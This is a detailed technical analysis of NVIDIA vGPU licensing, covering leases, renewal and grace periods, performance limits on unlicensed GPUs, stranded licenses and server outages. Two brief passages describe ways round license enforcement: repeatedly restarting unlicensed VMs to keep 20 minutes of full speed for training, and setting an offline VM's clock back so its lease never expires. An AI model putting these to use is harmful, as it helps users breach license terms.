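The administrator of a VM can set the lease length with LicenseInterval, which accepts values from 10 to 10,080 minutes (seven days). The release 16 guide gives a default of 1,440 minutes (one day).

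The server has settings of its own, which can override this value. In the guide to NLS 3.6.1, Nvidia lists three:

- **Lease Duration** applies when a VM's request does not specify a length.
- **Maximum Lease Duration** shortens any longer request.
- **Minimum Lease Duration** lengthens any shorter request.

A VM that requests a seven-day lease from a server with a one-day maximum gets one day. Whoever administers the VM can edit LicenseInterval but can't use it to exceed the server's maximum. However, the customer's own administrators set that maximum on either kind of server.

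A VM requests a specific lease length only if someone has set LicenseInterval. Otherwise the server's Lease Duration setting determines the length. Nvidia's description of that setting gives no default, so the one-day default in the client guide may be wrong for a particular server. An administrator who depends on it should check the server's settings.

### Renewal

A VM tries to renew its lease before the lease expires. A server setting determines what share of the lease must pass before the VM can renew. In Nvidia's example, a one-day lease has a 20% renewal setting, so the VM tries to renew every 4.8 hours. If it can't reach the server, it has 19.2 hours left to restore the connection. These figures imply that each successful renewal starts a new full-length lease.

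Nvidia used 15% in its performance tests of both CLS and DLS. This may be the default, but Nvidia does not say so in its description of the setting. At 15%, a VM with a one-day lease contacts the server every 3.6 hours.

It is also unclear how often a VM retries a failed renewal. The 2018 logs show only failed checkouts at boot. If a VM retries renewals as often as it retried those checkouts, it would reconnect within a minute or two after the server comes back online.

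The expiry time that `nvidia-smi -q` prints on a licensed VM shows whether renewals are working. With a one-day lease that renews after 15% of its duration, a healthy VM always has more than 20 hours left. If it has less, at least one renewal has failed.

The expiry time is in GMT, but the time at the top of the output has no time zone and is probably local. The sample output in the release 16 guide appears to show a VM still licensed twelve minutes after its lease expired, probably because the VM's clock was set to a time zone ahead of GMT.

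### Return at shutdown

When a VM shuts down cleanly, the service returns the license and the server can lease it to another VM. The return takes about two seconds in the 2018 log. If the VM crashes or someone cuts its power, the license normally stays checked out until the lease expires.

Linux VMs return licenses over port 443, the same port they use for checkout and renewal. Windows VMs use port 80 to return licenses during shutdown, according to the NLS 3.6.1 guide. The release 16 guide instead assigns port 80 to Windows VMs that have not shut down cleanly, and gives a separate address for this traffic, `api.licensing.nvidia.com`. Checkouts and renewals from a CLS go to `api.cls.licensing.nvidia.com`.

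Either way, the firewall has to allow both ports and both addresses. If it allows only port 443, Windows VMs can still get and renew licenses, so the mistake may go unnoticed until the pool runs short of licenses.

VMs can keep their licenses while they are powered off if an administrator turns on a server setting called Offline Lease.

### One day or seven days without contact

Nvidia's documents give different limits for how long a VM can run normally after it loses contact with the license server. The release 16 guide says a VM with one of the graphics products may run without contact for up to one day, after which the user gets a warning that the license has expired. The AI Enterprise 8 documentation gives a VM with vGPU for Compute a grace period of seven days at full capability. Nvidia describes this period as the default for a CLS and configurable for a DLS.

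The figures may differ simply because the two documents cover different products, in which case both could be right. But all four products get their leases from the same license system, and the NLS 3.6.1 guide has no separate lease settings for compute. Nvidia also gives a single answer in its NLS FAQ for what happens when a client loses its connection, and refers readers to the client guide, where the limit is one day.

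The seven days may also just be a longer lease. Seven days is the highest value that LicenseInterval allows, and a DLS administrator can configure the lease length. Nvidia (2025) provides some support for this in a known issue for vGPU release 19. Licenses from VMs that were not shut down cleanly stay checked out for seven days, and the remedy is to shorten LicenseInterval. That remedy makes sense only if the lease lasts seven days.

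However, this text may be outdated. The issue's reference number is less than half that of an issue about NLS, so the issue probably dates from the time of the old license server. Nvidia already used seven days there as the limit on how long a backup server could replace a failed one.

The sample output on the AI Enterprise page is stronger evidence against a seven-day lease. Someone ran the command on a VM with an H100 at 16:49 on June 17, 2025, and the lease was due to expire at 08:59 GMT the next day. Whatever time zone the first time is in, the lease had at most about 30 hours left. A seven-day lease with regular renewals would have had more than five days left.

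That leaves a one-day lease followed by a grace period, during which the GPU keeps full capability without a valid license. This fits both the sample output and Nvidia's term "grace period". But Nvidia writes in the NLS 3.6.1 guide that a license becomes invalid on the VM when the lease ends. The guide lists no setting for a grace period after that, although the AI Enterprise page describes the seven days as configurable.

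The documents are inconclusive, but one day is the better-supported figure for the graphics products. For vGPU for Compute, a one-day lease followed by a grace period seems most likely, but the sample could also come from a VM with an unusually short lease. Even if the grace period exists, it is unclear whether its seven days begin at the last contact or when the lease expires.

An operator can measure how long a license lasts without contact by disconnecting a licensed test VM from the server and timing how long its GPU keeps full speed. Until then, it is safer to assume that a VM may lose its license after one day without contact, and that a VM someone wants to stop may continue at full speed for eight days.

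### Surviving outages and withdrawing licenses

A long lease protects a VM when the server fails, but it also delays the effect of withdrawing a license. Three quantities determine both:

- **L** is the lease length.
- **r** is the time between renewals.
- **G** is the grace period after the lease expires, which may be zero.

Suppose the server fails at time t after a VM's last renewal. The lease has L − t left, so the GPU keeps full capability for another L − t + G. The worst moment for a failure is just before the next renewal, when t is almost equal to r. A running VM therefore survives any outage shorter than

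**L − r + G**

apart from the short time it needs to reconnect after the server returns.

Now suppose that the server keeps running, but an administrator withdraws the VM's license. Nvidia's list of network ports shows connections from the VM to the server only, so the server apparently can't contact the VM to revoke a lease. The VM can learn of the withdrawal at its next renewal at the earliest. If the driver gave up the lease as soon as the server refused to renew it, the withdrawal would take effect within r. Nvidia does not describe such behavior, and a VM whose owner has disconnected it would never receive the refusal. If the VM renewed just before the withdrawal, the license can stay usable for up to

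**L + G**

The table gives results for three lease lengths, with and without a seven-day grace period after expiry. It assumes that VMs renew after 15% of the lease.

| Lease length L | Time between renewals r | Survives an outage of at least, G = 0 | Usable after withdrawal for up to, G = 0 | Survives an outage of at least, G = 7 days | Usable after withdrawal for up to, G = 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
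| 1 hour | 9 min | 51 min | 1 hour | 7 days 51 min | 7 days 1 hour |
| 1 day | 3 h 36 min | 20 h 24 min | 1 day | 7 days 20 h 24 min | 8 days |
| 7 days | 25 h 12 min | 5 days 22 h 48 min | 7 days | 12 days 22 h 48 min | 14 days |

The guaranteed protection against outages and the longest delay after a withdrawal differ only by r. An operator who wants VMs to survive a weekend without the server has to accept that a withdrawn license may also keep working for a weekend. Renewing more often adds some protection without lengthening the delay, but never raises the protection above L + G.

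If G is seven days, the lease length matters much less. Shortening the lease from one day to one hour reduces the longest delay only from eight days to just over seven. If the seven days instead begin at the last contact, the longest delay is seven days for any lease of up to seven days. Anyone who wants to stop a GPU quickly would therefore need to shorten the grace period.

Short leases also put more load on the server. Each VM sends one request every r seconds, so a server that handles c requests per second can support about c × r VMs. Nvidia measured 40 requests per second for a CLS and 5 for a DLS of the minimum size. With renewal at 15%, this gives:

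| Lease length | VMs on a CLS | VMs on the smallest DLS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3,500 | 450 |
| 1 hour | 21,000 | 2,700 |
| 1 day | 518,000 | 64,800 |

The CLS figures come from Nvidia, and the DLS figures follow from the same formula. One-hour leases are therefore practical for most companies. Ten-minute leases could overload a small DLS, and without a grace period, a VM would lose its license after an interruption of less than nine minutes.

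### One workstation during an outage

Suppose one of the engineering company's head-office workstations has a vWS license with a one-day lease and a renewal interval of 15% of the lease. The workstation starts at 08:00 on a Monday, and the license server fails that evening.

| Time | What happens | Lease expires |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:00 | The VM boots and takes a license | Tuesday 08:00 |
| Monday 11:36 | The VM renews | Tuesday 11:36 |
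| Monday 15:12 | The VM renews again | Tuesday 15:12 |
| Monday 18:00 | The server fails, with no effect on the VM | Tuesday 15:12 |
| Monday 18:48 | The next renewal fails, and the VM starts retrying | Tuesday 15:12 |
| Tuesday 15:12 | The lease expires, 21 hours and 12 minutes into the outage | Expired |

If the server returns at 09:00 on Tuesday, the VM renews its license at its next attempt and the user is unaffected. If the server stays down, the license expires at 15:12 that day and the VM's GPU will be throttled.

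If the AI Enterprise page is right, a VM with vGPU for Compute and the same lease would keep full capability longer, until 15:12 on the following Monday if the seven days begin at the last contact, or 15:12 on the following Tuesday if they begin when the lease expires.

Restarting a VM during an outage can shorten its time at full capability. If the user shuts the workstation down on Monday night and starts it again on Tuesday morning, it needs a new license at boot and can't get one. It then runs at full capability for only 20 minutes, instead of until Tuesday afternoon if it had stayed on. Offline Lease may prevent this, since VMs then keep their licenses while powered off, but Nvidia does not describe how such a VM behaves when it starts without a connection. Until administrators know that the server is working, they should tell users not to restart VMs to fix licensing faults.

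The failed renewal at 18:48 is the first sign of trouble on the VM, more than 20 hours before the user is affected. Windows displays a pop-up message and logs the failure, while Linux only logs it. Many administrators would want to suppress the routine messages about requesting and acquiring licenses, but the setting that does this, DisableSpecificPopups, also suppresses the message about failed renewals. A company that uses it should monitor the logs or the expiry times instead.

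### The clock check

Leases depend on clock time, so the clocks of the VM and the server may differ by at most ten minutes. If they differ by more, the request fails with the message "The allowed time to process response has expired", which is easy to mistake for a sign of a slow network. Nvidia gives the issue the status "Not a bug" and still lists it in its documentation of November 5, 2026.

A clock that misses a daylight saving change is an hour off and fails the check. Computers that keep time internally in GMT should not have this problem, because daylight saving changes only the time they display. The risk is greater when a VM takes local time from its host or someone sets the clock by hand.

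The failure may not show immediately. If the clocks change early on a Sunday and a running VM misses the change, its renewals presumably fail from then on, but it still has most of a one-day lease. The lease runs out late on Sunday or early on Monday, so users may not notice until Monday morning, when the connection to the clock change is no longer obvious.

When a checkout fails, Nvidia suggests looking in the VM's log for messages such as "Clock skew detected" and "Timestamp mismatch". The remedy is to synchronize the VM with a time server and restart it. At a site with a DLS, the administrator should also check the appliance's clock, since an error there would affect every VM.

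The ten-minute allowance hardly matters for a one-day lease, but it could nearly double how long a license stays usable under the shortest lease, which is also ten minutes. A VM whose clock is nine minutes slow would pass the check and, if it judges expiry by its own clock, treat the lease as valid for nine minutes too long.

A more serious weakness is that the VM can compare its clock with the server's only while the two are in contact. Someone could disconnect a licensed VM and set its clock back repeatedly, so that the lease never appeared to expire. The driver may have a defense against this, such as a timer that ignores clock changes, but Nvidia does not document one. The limit of L + G therefore holds only if the VM measures time correctly while offline.

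## What happens to a GPU without a license

A VM that boots without a license can use its GPU at full capability for 20 minutes. With the graphics products, the driver then reduces performance in two stages, the second beginning 24 hours after boot. With vGPU for Compute, Nvidia describes only one stage, in which compute performance falls to "an idle level".

### The schedule for the graphics products

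In its client guide for release 16, Nvidia gives these limits for vApps, vPC and vWS:

| Time since boot | Frame rate | CUDA programs | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Normal | Normal | None |
| 20 minutes to 24 hours | At most 15 frames per second | Slower | None |
| More than 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second | Stop working | Smaller resource allocations on a vGPU |

The schedule starts when the VM boots and loads the guest driver. A whole GPU that needs a vWS license follows the same schedule, but without the limit on resource allocations, which applies only to vGPUs. Nvidia does not specify which resources this limit affects, or by how much. It warns that some programs will not draw correctly or will report errors when they start.

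Nvidia gave the same schedule for release 13. The release 20.0 guide still lists the reductions after 20 minutes and 24 hours, but not the specific limits. The limits are probably unchanged, but an administrator who needs exact figures for a current release would have to test an unlicensed VM.

Because the time runs from boot and Nvidia mentions no record that carries over between boots, restarting an unlicensed VM apparently gives it another 20 minutes at full capability. Someone could train an AI model without a license by saving the model's progress, restarting the VM and continuing. If each restart took five minutes and the training then ran for 15, the GPU would be working three-quarters of the time. Training this way would probably breach the license agreement's ban on bypassing technical limits.

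The schedule is less clear for a VM that loses its license after running for several days. Taken literally, it would put the VM straight into the 24-hour stage, but the driver may instead start counting when the license expires.

### What the limits mean for different users

An ordinary monitor shows 60 images per second, or one every 17 milliseconds. At 15 frames per second, a new image appears every 67 milliseconds, so an office worker would notice jerky scrolling and video but could still write documents and answer email. At 3 frames per second, images are a third of a second apart. The mouse pointer jumps across the screen, typed letters appear late, and video is unwatchable. An office desktop that shuts down every evening would never be slowed to 3 frames per second.

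An engineer using a design program is worse off, because rotating a 3D model smoothly takes a high frame rate. At 15 frames per second, rotating the model is unpleasant but possible. Any part of the program that uses CUDA, such as a simulation or a realistic rendering, also slows down. After 24 hours those parts fail, and the program may not start. On a whole GPU, programs started in the degraded state can't use the high-resolution displays that a vWS license allows.

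Training a model doesn't display images, so the frame rate doesn't matter. On an unlicensed Q-series vGPU, training slows down after 20 minutes, and its CUDA calls fail after 24 hours. The training program normally stops then and loses any progress it hasn't saved.

Nvidia gives no figure for the slowdown in the first stage, but the figure matters for long jobs. Suppose a training run takes ten hours at full speed and starts as soon as the VM boots. It completes 20 minutes of work before the slowdown. It then has 23 hours and 40 minutes to do the remaining 9 hours and 40 minutes of work, so it finishes in time only if the GPU keeps at least 41% of its normal speed.

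### The rule for vGPU for Compute

According to Nvidia's documentation for AI Enterprise 8, an unlicensed VM runs at full capability for 20 minutes, after which its compute performance falls to "an idle level" until it acquires a license. Nvidia uses the same wording for release 8.1 and does not quantify the idle level in either place.

The phrase could mean that the GPU does almost no work. It could also mean that the chip runs at its idle clock speed, so programs would continue at a fraction of their normal speed. The first meaning fits the words "compute performance" better, but the two differ too much to rely on wording alone. An operator could find out which is right by running the same short CUDA test on an unlicensed VM 10 minutes and 30 minutes after boot.

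It is also unclear whether CUDA still stops working after 24 hours. Under the schedule in the release 13 guide, which covered both the compute and graphics products, CUDA calls failed at that point. Nvidia mentions no such stage for AI Enterprise 8, so either it has dropped the stage for compute or the newer table is incomplete. A test would need to run for more than a day to check.

One unlicensed VM could slow a whole training run that uses many GPUs, because the GPUs usually exchange results after every step and each has to wait for the slowest. This can be harder for the run's owner to notice than a crash, because there may be no error message.

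### From immediate limits to a grace period

Nvidia restricted its early licensed vGPUs from boot until the VM acquired a license, with no 20-minute period. The August 2016 guide gives this rule for GRID 2.5, but it probably dates from GRID 2.0 in September 2015, since Nvidia's list of changes for the 2016 edition does not include it.

Even a VM that worked correctly started in the restricted state. In the guide's sample log, the licensing service starts at 15:40:06 and acquires a license at 15:40:24, so the vGPU would have been restricted for at least 18 seconds.

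Nvidia then changed the rule several times:

| Release | What an unlicensed vGPU could do |
|---|---|
| GRID 2.5 | 3 frames per second, at most 1280×1024 pixels, limited resources |
| GRID 3.0 and 4.1 | Everything, with warnings |
| 5, 6.0 and 6.1 | As in GRID 2.5, and no CUDA |
| Later releases of 6, and 8 | As in release 5, but without the resolution limit |
| 11.0 onward | Everything at first, then less over time |

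The lenient policy of GRID 4.1 goes at least as far back as GRID 3.0, for which Nvidia promised full capability without a license. The immediate limits were back in release 5, when Nvidia also disabled CUDA on unlicensed vGPUs, making the penalty much harsher for anyone using a vGPU for computation. Nvidia removed the resolution limit after release 6.1 but still listed the other limits for release 8.

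Nvidia introduced the present approach in release 11.0, and the release notes list a "licensing grace period" for virtual and physical GPUs among the new features. MG (2020) announced the release on Nvidia's developer forum that July. The post, *vGPU 11.0 Released (09.07.2020)*, highlights a feature that lets customers combine drivers from two release families, but does not mention the change to licensing.

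In the release notes, Nvidia gives no reason for the grace period. A short network fault at boot probably no longer affects users. Programs that start automatically with the VM also no longer start in a restricted state, which could have meant restarting them after the license arrived.

Some of Nvidia's help pages still mix the old and new rules. In a help page for the Nvidia Control Panel, the Windows program for changing GPU settings, Nvidia correctly writes that a vGPU starts at full capability and degrades over time, but then lists only the limits of 3 frames per second, restricted resources and no CUDA, without saying when they begin. A reader could easily conclude that these limits apply soon after boot, but under the release 16 schedule they begin a day later. On a related page, Nvidia still describes reduced capability from the start. Both pages are copyrighted 2017–2023, so Nvidia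 apparently revised them, or at least their dates, after the rule changed in 2020.

### Getting full capability back

The driver removes the limits when the VM acquires a license, without a VM restart. For AI Enterprise 8, Nvidia writes that this happens immediately. The licensing service keeps retrying, so if a network fault prevented licensing, the GPU recovers automatically once the connection returns.

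Programs may take longer to recover than the GPU. In the release 16 guide, Nvidia warns that a program started in the degraded state might need a restart before it can use the licensed features. This advice has barely changed since 2016. A design program that opened with errors should therefore be the first thing to restart. If a training program stopped because CUDA failed, someone has to restart it from its last saved state.

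Remote desktop sessions can also freeze intermittently after a Linux VM acquires a license, according to Nvidia's list of known issues, updated on November 5, 2026. A user who sees this may wrongly assume that the VM is still unlicensed.

If a VM is already degraded and the license server is still down, restarting the whole VM should give the user 20 minutes at full capability, enough to finish and save urgent work. This helps only if the VM no longer has a valid lease.

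### What users and administrators see

On Windows, the driver shows a pop-up when the license changes to any of six states: unlicensed, requesting, acquired, request failed, renewal failed or expired. An administrator can turn off the expiry message with DisableExpirationPopups. Even if the administrator also uses DisableSpecificPopups, users still see a pop-up when a VM is unlicensed or a license request has failed.

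On Linux, the driver writes only to the general system log (`messages` on Red Hat Enterprise Linux, `syslog` on Ubuntu). Nvidia's graphical settings program for Linux has a license management page, but it stays hidden unless an administrator sets EnableUI to TRUE. Most AI servers run Linux and have nobody at the screen, so slow training may be the first sign anyone notices.

On Windows, the log is a text file named `Log.NVDisplay.Container.exe.log` in a folder under the public documents. The driver starts a new file when the current one reaches 16 MB, and deletes the oldest once there are more than 16 files. Logging is on by default on both systems.

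The log helps administrators find out why a VM has no license. For example, "Failed server communication" suggests a network problem. Nvidia's examples of logged events include acquiring, returning and losing a license, but not the start of a slowdown, so an administrator may have to compare the time of the VM's last boot with the schedule to work out which stage it has reached.

The status in `nvidia-smi -q` may also help show which stage an unlicensed GPU has reached. Nvidia's management library, which programs use to query its GPUs, has several codes for a missing license. Nvidia's *vGPU Structs* lists "unlicensed unrestricted", "unlicensed restricted" and plain "unlicensed". Nvidia does not define these codes, but they could correspond to the first 20 minutes, the rest of the first day and the time after that.

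VMware shows two of these labels, "Unlicensed" and "Unlicensed (Restricted)", in its instructions for fixing AI VMs that start without a license. It attributes both to a token that is invalid, expired or in the wrong format. Both can appear in `vgpu-install.log`, which, judging by its name, records the driver's installation. If so, a VM could show either label long before 24 hours have passed, and the labels would match the three periods less closely.

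### Crashes and false alarms

Programs that expect CUDA can crash when it's unavailable. Nvidia's *Luxmark causes a segmentation fault on an unlicensed Linux client* (2026) describes such a crash in LuxMark, which measures a GPU's speed by rendering images. On an unlicensed Linux VM, LuxMark crashes after it tries and fails to create a CUDA object. Nvidia gives this the status "Not an NVIDIA bug", which is fair in that LuxMark should check for the failure. But a user who sees only the crash has little reason to suspect a missing license.

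Nvidia says that LuxMark crashes on a VM that boots without a license and that CUDA is disabled in unlicensed mode. Under the rules for releases 5 to 8, CUDA was disabled from the start. Under the staged schedule, LuxMark should run normally at first, then slowly, and crash only after 24 hours. Nvidia's description probably dates from an older release, although the company published it again for release 20.0.

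In releases 20.0 and 20.1, the Manage License page of the Nvidia Control Panel may report a licensed VM as unlicensed if several people have desktop sessions open on it. Nvidia attributes this to outdated data in the Control Panel and notes that `nvidia-smi` and the license server still show the correct status. An administrator should check either of these before changing any settings.

Low frame rates have other causes too. Nvidia lists a known issue on Linux in which the frame rate may drop to 1 frame per second after several minutes. The timing means this could be mistaken for a licensing problem, but an unlicensed GPU should still run at 15 frames per second for most of the first day.

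### Which software applies the limits

Nvidia does not say which component slows the GPU. It could be the guest driver, the Virtual GPU Manager on the hypervisor, or firmware (software that runs on the GPU itself). Most of the evidence suggests it is the guest driver.

The VM handles its own licensing. The licensing service, its settings and the token are all inside the VM, and Nvidia tells administrators to check the license status there, not on the hypervisor. A user in the forum thread *How to configure vGPU license on the Linux host for KVM passthrough* learned this in October 2025 after trying to license the physical server. The user had installed Nvidia's host software but found neither the usual settings folder nor the `nvidia-gridd` service. They created the folder by hand, added a token and restarted the host's vGPU service, but still got no license information.

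That thread shows only where the VM's license request comes from. Bare-metal servers are better evidence of where the slowdown happens. They have no hypervisor or Virtual GPU Manager, yet the release 16 guide gives the same frame-rate and CUDA limits for them, so Nvidia must be able to apply those limits without host software. The schedule also starts when the driver loads, which would make sense if the driver tracks the time.

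The Virtual GPU Manager may still be involved in restricting unlicensed vGPUs, since the limit on resource allocations applies only to vGPUs and the Virtual GPU Manager reserves their memory.

The limits aren't fixed permanently in the chip, but firmware could still apply them. Newer GPUs load some of their firmware together with the driver, so a driver update could change limits in that firmware too. If the guest driver alone applies the limits, they depend on software inside an operating system that the customer controls.

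## Licenses that are not returned and pools that run out

A VM that crashes or is deleted can't return its license, so the server keeps the license assigned to that VM until the lease expires. If enough of these leases build up, new VMs can't get a license even though the company has paid for more licenses than its running VMs need.

### Machines that stop without warning

Nvidia's *Licenses remain checked out when VMs are forcibly powered off* (2025), the known issue with the seven-day figure, concerns non-persistent VMs, which exist for one session or task and are then discarded. Nvidia's example is an automated test environment, where VMs change constantly and don't always shut down properly. Nvidia marks the issue as closed but still includes it in the list of known issues dated November 5, 2026.

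The seven days seem to come from the old license server. In *License Server*, a thread started by forbsy on Nvidia's developer forum, an Nvidia support engineer says that leases on that server time out after seven days by default. By December 2021 the default was one day even on the old server, according to Luk (2021) in *Releasing NVIDIA RTX Virtual Workstation License(s) on the License Server Manager*. Nvidia probably shortened the default and never updated the known issue. With default settings, a license today is more likely to be stranded for one day than for seven.

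Normally, a VM that crashes and restarts doesn't cause a shortage. It keeps the same MAC address, so the server recognizes it and doesn't assign it a second license. Licenses run short when VMs never restart, or restart with a different address.

### Desktops that last for one session

Instant clones are the worst case because they never start up again. Omnissa Horizon (formerly VMware Horizon), which is software for running virtual desktops, creates an instant clone by quickly copying a prepared VM to make a desktop for a user, and deletes the clone when the user logs out.

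Nvidia's *When a licensed client deployed by using VMware instant clone technology is destroyed…* explains that Horizon deletes the VM without cleanly shutting down its operating system, so the VM doesn't return its license. Every logout can therefore leave a license unreturned, whereas on ordinary desktops only crashes and power cuts do. Nvidia classifies the issue as "Not an NVIDIA bug", which is fair because Horizon deletes the VM, but customers can still run out of licenses.

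Nvidia's workaround is to choose two options when creating the group of desktops in Horizon:

- **Floating user assignment** gives each user any free desktop, not a permanent one of their own.
- **All Machines Up-Front provisioning** creates the full number of desktops at the start, not as users need them.

New clones can then reuse the MAC addresses of deleted ones. Nvidia doesn't explain why this helps, but the server presumably treats the new clone as the old machine and gives it the existing lease. A group of 50 desktops would use only 50 addresses and hold at most 50 leases, however often people log in and out.

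All 50 desktops run all the time and take a license at boot, so the company needs 50 licenses even if only 30 people are working. The EnableLicenseOnLogin setting might reduce that number if the driver supports it. With instant clones, the setting would work only if each VM finished returning its license before Horizon deleted the VM, so it needs testing first.

A Horizon administrator posting as Pascal on VMware's community forum ran desktops on Nvidia's M10 cards and saw "oversubscribed licenses" on the license server, with some machine names listed twice. Pascal doesn't say whether the desktops were instant clones. But a new desktop with a deleted one's name and a different MAC address would produce this kind of double entry, because the server would count two machines.

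### One machine with two licenses

A single VM can also end up with two licenses, because the MAC address by which the server identifies it can change. In Nvidia's guide for release 16, this happens in three steps:

1. A VM with a license stops abruptly, and the license stays assigned to its first MAC address.
2. An administrator changes the VM's network configuration, for example by adding or replacing a network adapter.
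3. The VM restarts. The server may now find a different address first, treat the VM as a new machine and give it a second license.

The first license then stays unavailable until its lease expires. To prevent this, the administrator can set LicenseHostId to the MAC address of one of the VM's network adapters, preferably one that nobody plans to remove. The server always uses that address, whatever other adapters the VM has.

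The value must contain only the letters and numbers of the address, as in `00005E0053FF`. It goes in the registry with the other licensing settings on Windows, and in `gridd.conf` on Linux. Nvidia's Linux example has two equals signs after the setting's name, which is probably a typo, since the other settings in the file have one.

Each VM needs its own LicenseHostId, so an administrator shouldn't set a fixed one in an image that many VMs share. Nvidia doesn't describe what the server does if two running VMs present the same address. The setting only keeps one VM's identity stable, so it doesn't help with instant clones that get new addresses.

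### How many licenses are stranded at once

The number of stranded licenses depends on how often VMs stop abruptly and how long each lease lasts. If *a* VMs a day stop without returning their licenses and never reclaim them, and the lease length is *L* days, the number stranded at any time is about

**a × L**

If 20 VMs a day shut down abruptly and each lease lasts seven days, the server holds up to 140 licenses for VMs that have stopped. The average is slightly lower, because part of a VM's lease has usually passed when the VM stops. If VMs renew after 15% of the lease, they stop on average 7.5% of the way through it, and the server holds about 130 of these licenses.

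Shorter leases strand fewer licenses but give less protection when the license server fails. The table applies the simple formula to 20 abrupt shutdowns a day. The last column assumes renewal after 15% of the lease and no grace period after expiry.

| Lease length | Licenses stranded | Running VMs survive a server outage of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 140 | 5 days 22 h 48 min |
| 1 day | 20 | 20 h 24 min |
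| 8 hours | 7 | 6 h 48 min |
| 4 hours | 3 | 3 h 24 min |
| 1 hour | 1 | 51 min |

Shortening the lease from seven days to one frees 120 licenses, and running VMs can still keep their licenses through most overnight outages. Shortening it again to four hours frees only 17 more, and a license server that fails in the evening could then leave every running VM without a license before morning. For most companies with this many abrupt shutdowns, one day seems reasonable unless the pool is very short of licenses.

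The engineering company has 60 vWS licenses at its head office. Suppose 50 workstations run at the busiest time, leaving ten licenses spare, and 20 VMs a day disappear without returning theirs. With a one-day lease, about 20 licenses are stranded, so ten of the 50 workstations can't get one. The longest lease that leaves enough licenses for all 50 is half a day (10 ÷ 20). But with a 12-hour lease, running VMs are sure to keep their licenses for only 10 hours and 12 minutes without the server. If it failed at 18:00, some workstations could start losing their licenses at 04:12.

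The company could instead keep the one-day lease and buy ten more licenses, which would cost $2,500 a year at Nvidia's suggested price. Ten more vGPU for Compute licenses could cost $45,000 a year, so a company with AI VMs has a much stronger reason to shorten the lease or fix the shutdowns.

The formula gives an average, so it doesn't cover a day when many VMs disappear at once. Luk once had to replace a whole set of desktops on the evening of their deployment because they needed a different amount of GPU memory. If the engineering company deleted all 50 workstations and created 50 new ones with new addresses, the old leases would leave only ten licenses for the new VMs. The other 40 would run unlicensed for up to a day, and the driver would start to slow their GPUs after 20 minutes. The company could avoid this by shutting down the old VMs cleanly before deleting them.

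### Shortening the lease

The usual advice for stranded licenses is to shorten the lease. Pascal still had the problem after cutting it from one day to eight hours. Another forum user found that four hours suited their site, and Pascal planned to try the same. Even four hours may be too long if every logout strands a license. With 300 logouts a day, an average of 50 licenses would be stranded at any given time, and more when many people log out at once.

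The lease was already one day, and Luk decided not to shorten it further in case the license server failed.

Shortening the lease also doesn't help immediately, because licenses that are already stranded presumably stay stranded until their original expiry. Luk gives a Windows registry path under `SOFTWARE\NVIDIA Corporation`, where drivers before release 15.0 kept their licensing settings. Newer drivers keep them under `SYSTEM\CurrentControlSet\Services\nvlddmkm`, so a value in the old location probably has no effect. On NLS, an administrator can avoid the registry by lowering the server's Maximum Lease Duration, which limits the leases of all its VMs.

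### Clearing leases by hand

Earlier versions of the old license server had an option to mark a machine as destroyed, which freed its license. A user, forbsy, installed a newer version and found the option gone. Simon, who seems to answer for Nvidia in the thread, replied that Flexera, which supplied the server software, had removed it.

The remaining method was to clear every lease on the server at once. Luk's version takes a few minutes:

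1. Download the license file from Nvidia's portal.
2. Stop the license service on the server.
3. Rename the folder in which the service keeps its data, so that the service creates an empty one.
4. Start the service and upload the license file.

The server's list of licensed machines is then empty, and running VMs reappear on it over time. An Nvidia support engineer told Luk that this doesn't harm desktops in use, so an administrator can do it during working hours. The 17-step procedure that Nvidia's support team gave in forbsy's thread also removes the licenses from the server's record on the portal and adds them back. A user who followed it and then restarted every VM wrote, "It's not elegant, but it worked".

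The support engineer's assurance makes sense if the company has enough licenses for all its running VMs. These VMs still hold valid leases and can take new ones when they next contact the server. But after the reset, the server has no record of those leases and may lend the licenses to other VMs first. If the pool is too small for all the VMs, some of those already running will then be unable to get a license.

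This method relied on the old server's files, so it doesn't work with NLS. Customers can't access the files of a CLS, and Nvidia restricts access to the software inside a DLS.

### Whether NLS can release a single lease

It is unclear whether an administrator can force NLS to release one VM's lease. NLS 3.6.1 has a forced release for node-locked licenses, so ordinary leases may have something similar. But Nvidia's instructions for that release's API, which lets an administrator's own scripts communicate with the server, show only how to list the leases on a server. The CLS API key gives scripts read-only access. Nvidia doesn't mention the function among the new features of NLS 4.0, but an earlier release could have introduced it. An administrator with an urgent shortage can look for a release option in the lease records on the portal or the appliance, and in the full API reference that Nvidia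 publishes separately.

If the option exists, it is safe only for VMs that are really gone, because a running VM could keep using its license after the server had leased it to another machine.

The DLS periodically deletes its records of inactive machines, and an administrator can choose how soon, but this setting doesn't free stranded leases. Nvidia defines an inactive machine as one with no license checked out, so a deleted VM with a stranded lease doesn't count as inactive until the lease expires.

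Stranded leases can also prevent administrators from moving licensed products to another virtual group. Nvidia's portal blocks the move while machines have licenses for those products checked out, and it has no obvious way to detect that a machine no longer exists.

### Finding stranded leases before the pool runs out

An administrator can find stranded leases by comparing the server's list of leases with the hypervisor's list of running VMs. Any lease without a running VM is probably stranded, and two leases with the same machine name are worth checking. A script can do this regularly through the API. Nvidia's sample command for listing the leases on a CLS mistakenly requests the license server's details, but the address in the instructions above it is correct. Manual searches are also easier in NLS 4.0, because the portal's search of past leases now accepts part of a machine's name.

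A quicker check is to look at the usage graphs, which show the highest, lowest and average number of leases by minute, hour or day. If a company's desktops shut down every evening but the number of leases stays high all night, the VMs aren't returning their licenses. On Windows VMs, a firewall that blocks port 80 can also cause this.

NLS can send an email when the share of licenses in use exceeds a chosen percentage, but an administrator must set up the alert, and a DLS needs access to a mail server. A separate option sends an email when a VM fails to get a license. Nvidia says NLS 4.0 fixed a fault that kept the server from sending this email even with the option on. Customers with a DLS from before that release are safer relying on the percentage alert, set low enough to leave time to react.

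When the percentage alert arrives, Nvidia advises customers to add licenses to the pool or plan to buy more. Looking for stranded leases first may save a customer from buying licenses to replace those still held by deleted machines.

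## Server outages, incompatible versions and backup servers

VMs can fail to get licenses even when the pool has plenty left. The cause may be an incompatible license server version, the network or a bug in Nvidia's software. VMs already running usually keep their licenses until their leases expire, so those that start or restart after the problem begins go unlicensed first.

An administrator should check which VMs are unlicensed before changing anything. If only VMs with a new driver are affected, the driver is probably faulty or incompatible with the license server. If every VM fails to get a license at its next renewal or restart, the server or the network is more likely to be the cause.

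### Drivers that are too new for the server

VMs with vGPU software 18.0 or later, or AI Enterprise 6.0 or later, can't get a license from a DLS older than 3.4. VMs with older drivers should still work on the same server, which makes the new driver look faulty. The problem should affect only customers who run their own DLS, because Nvidia updates the CLS itself.

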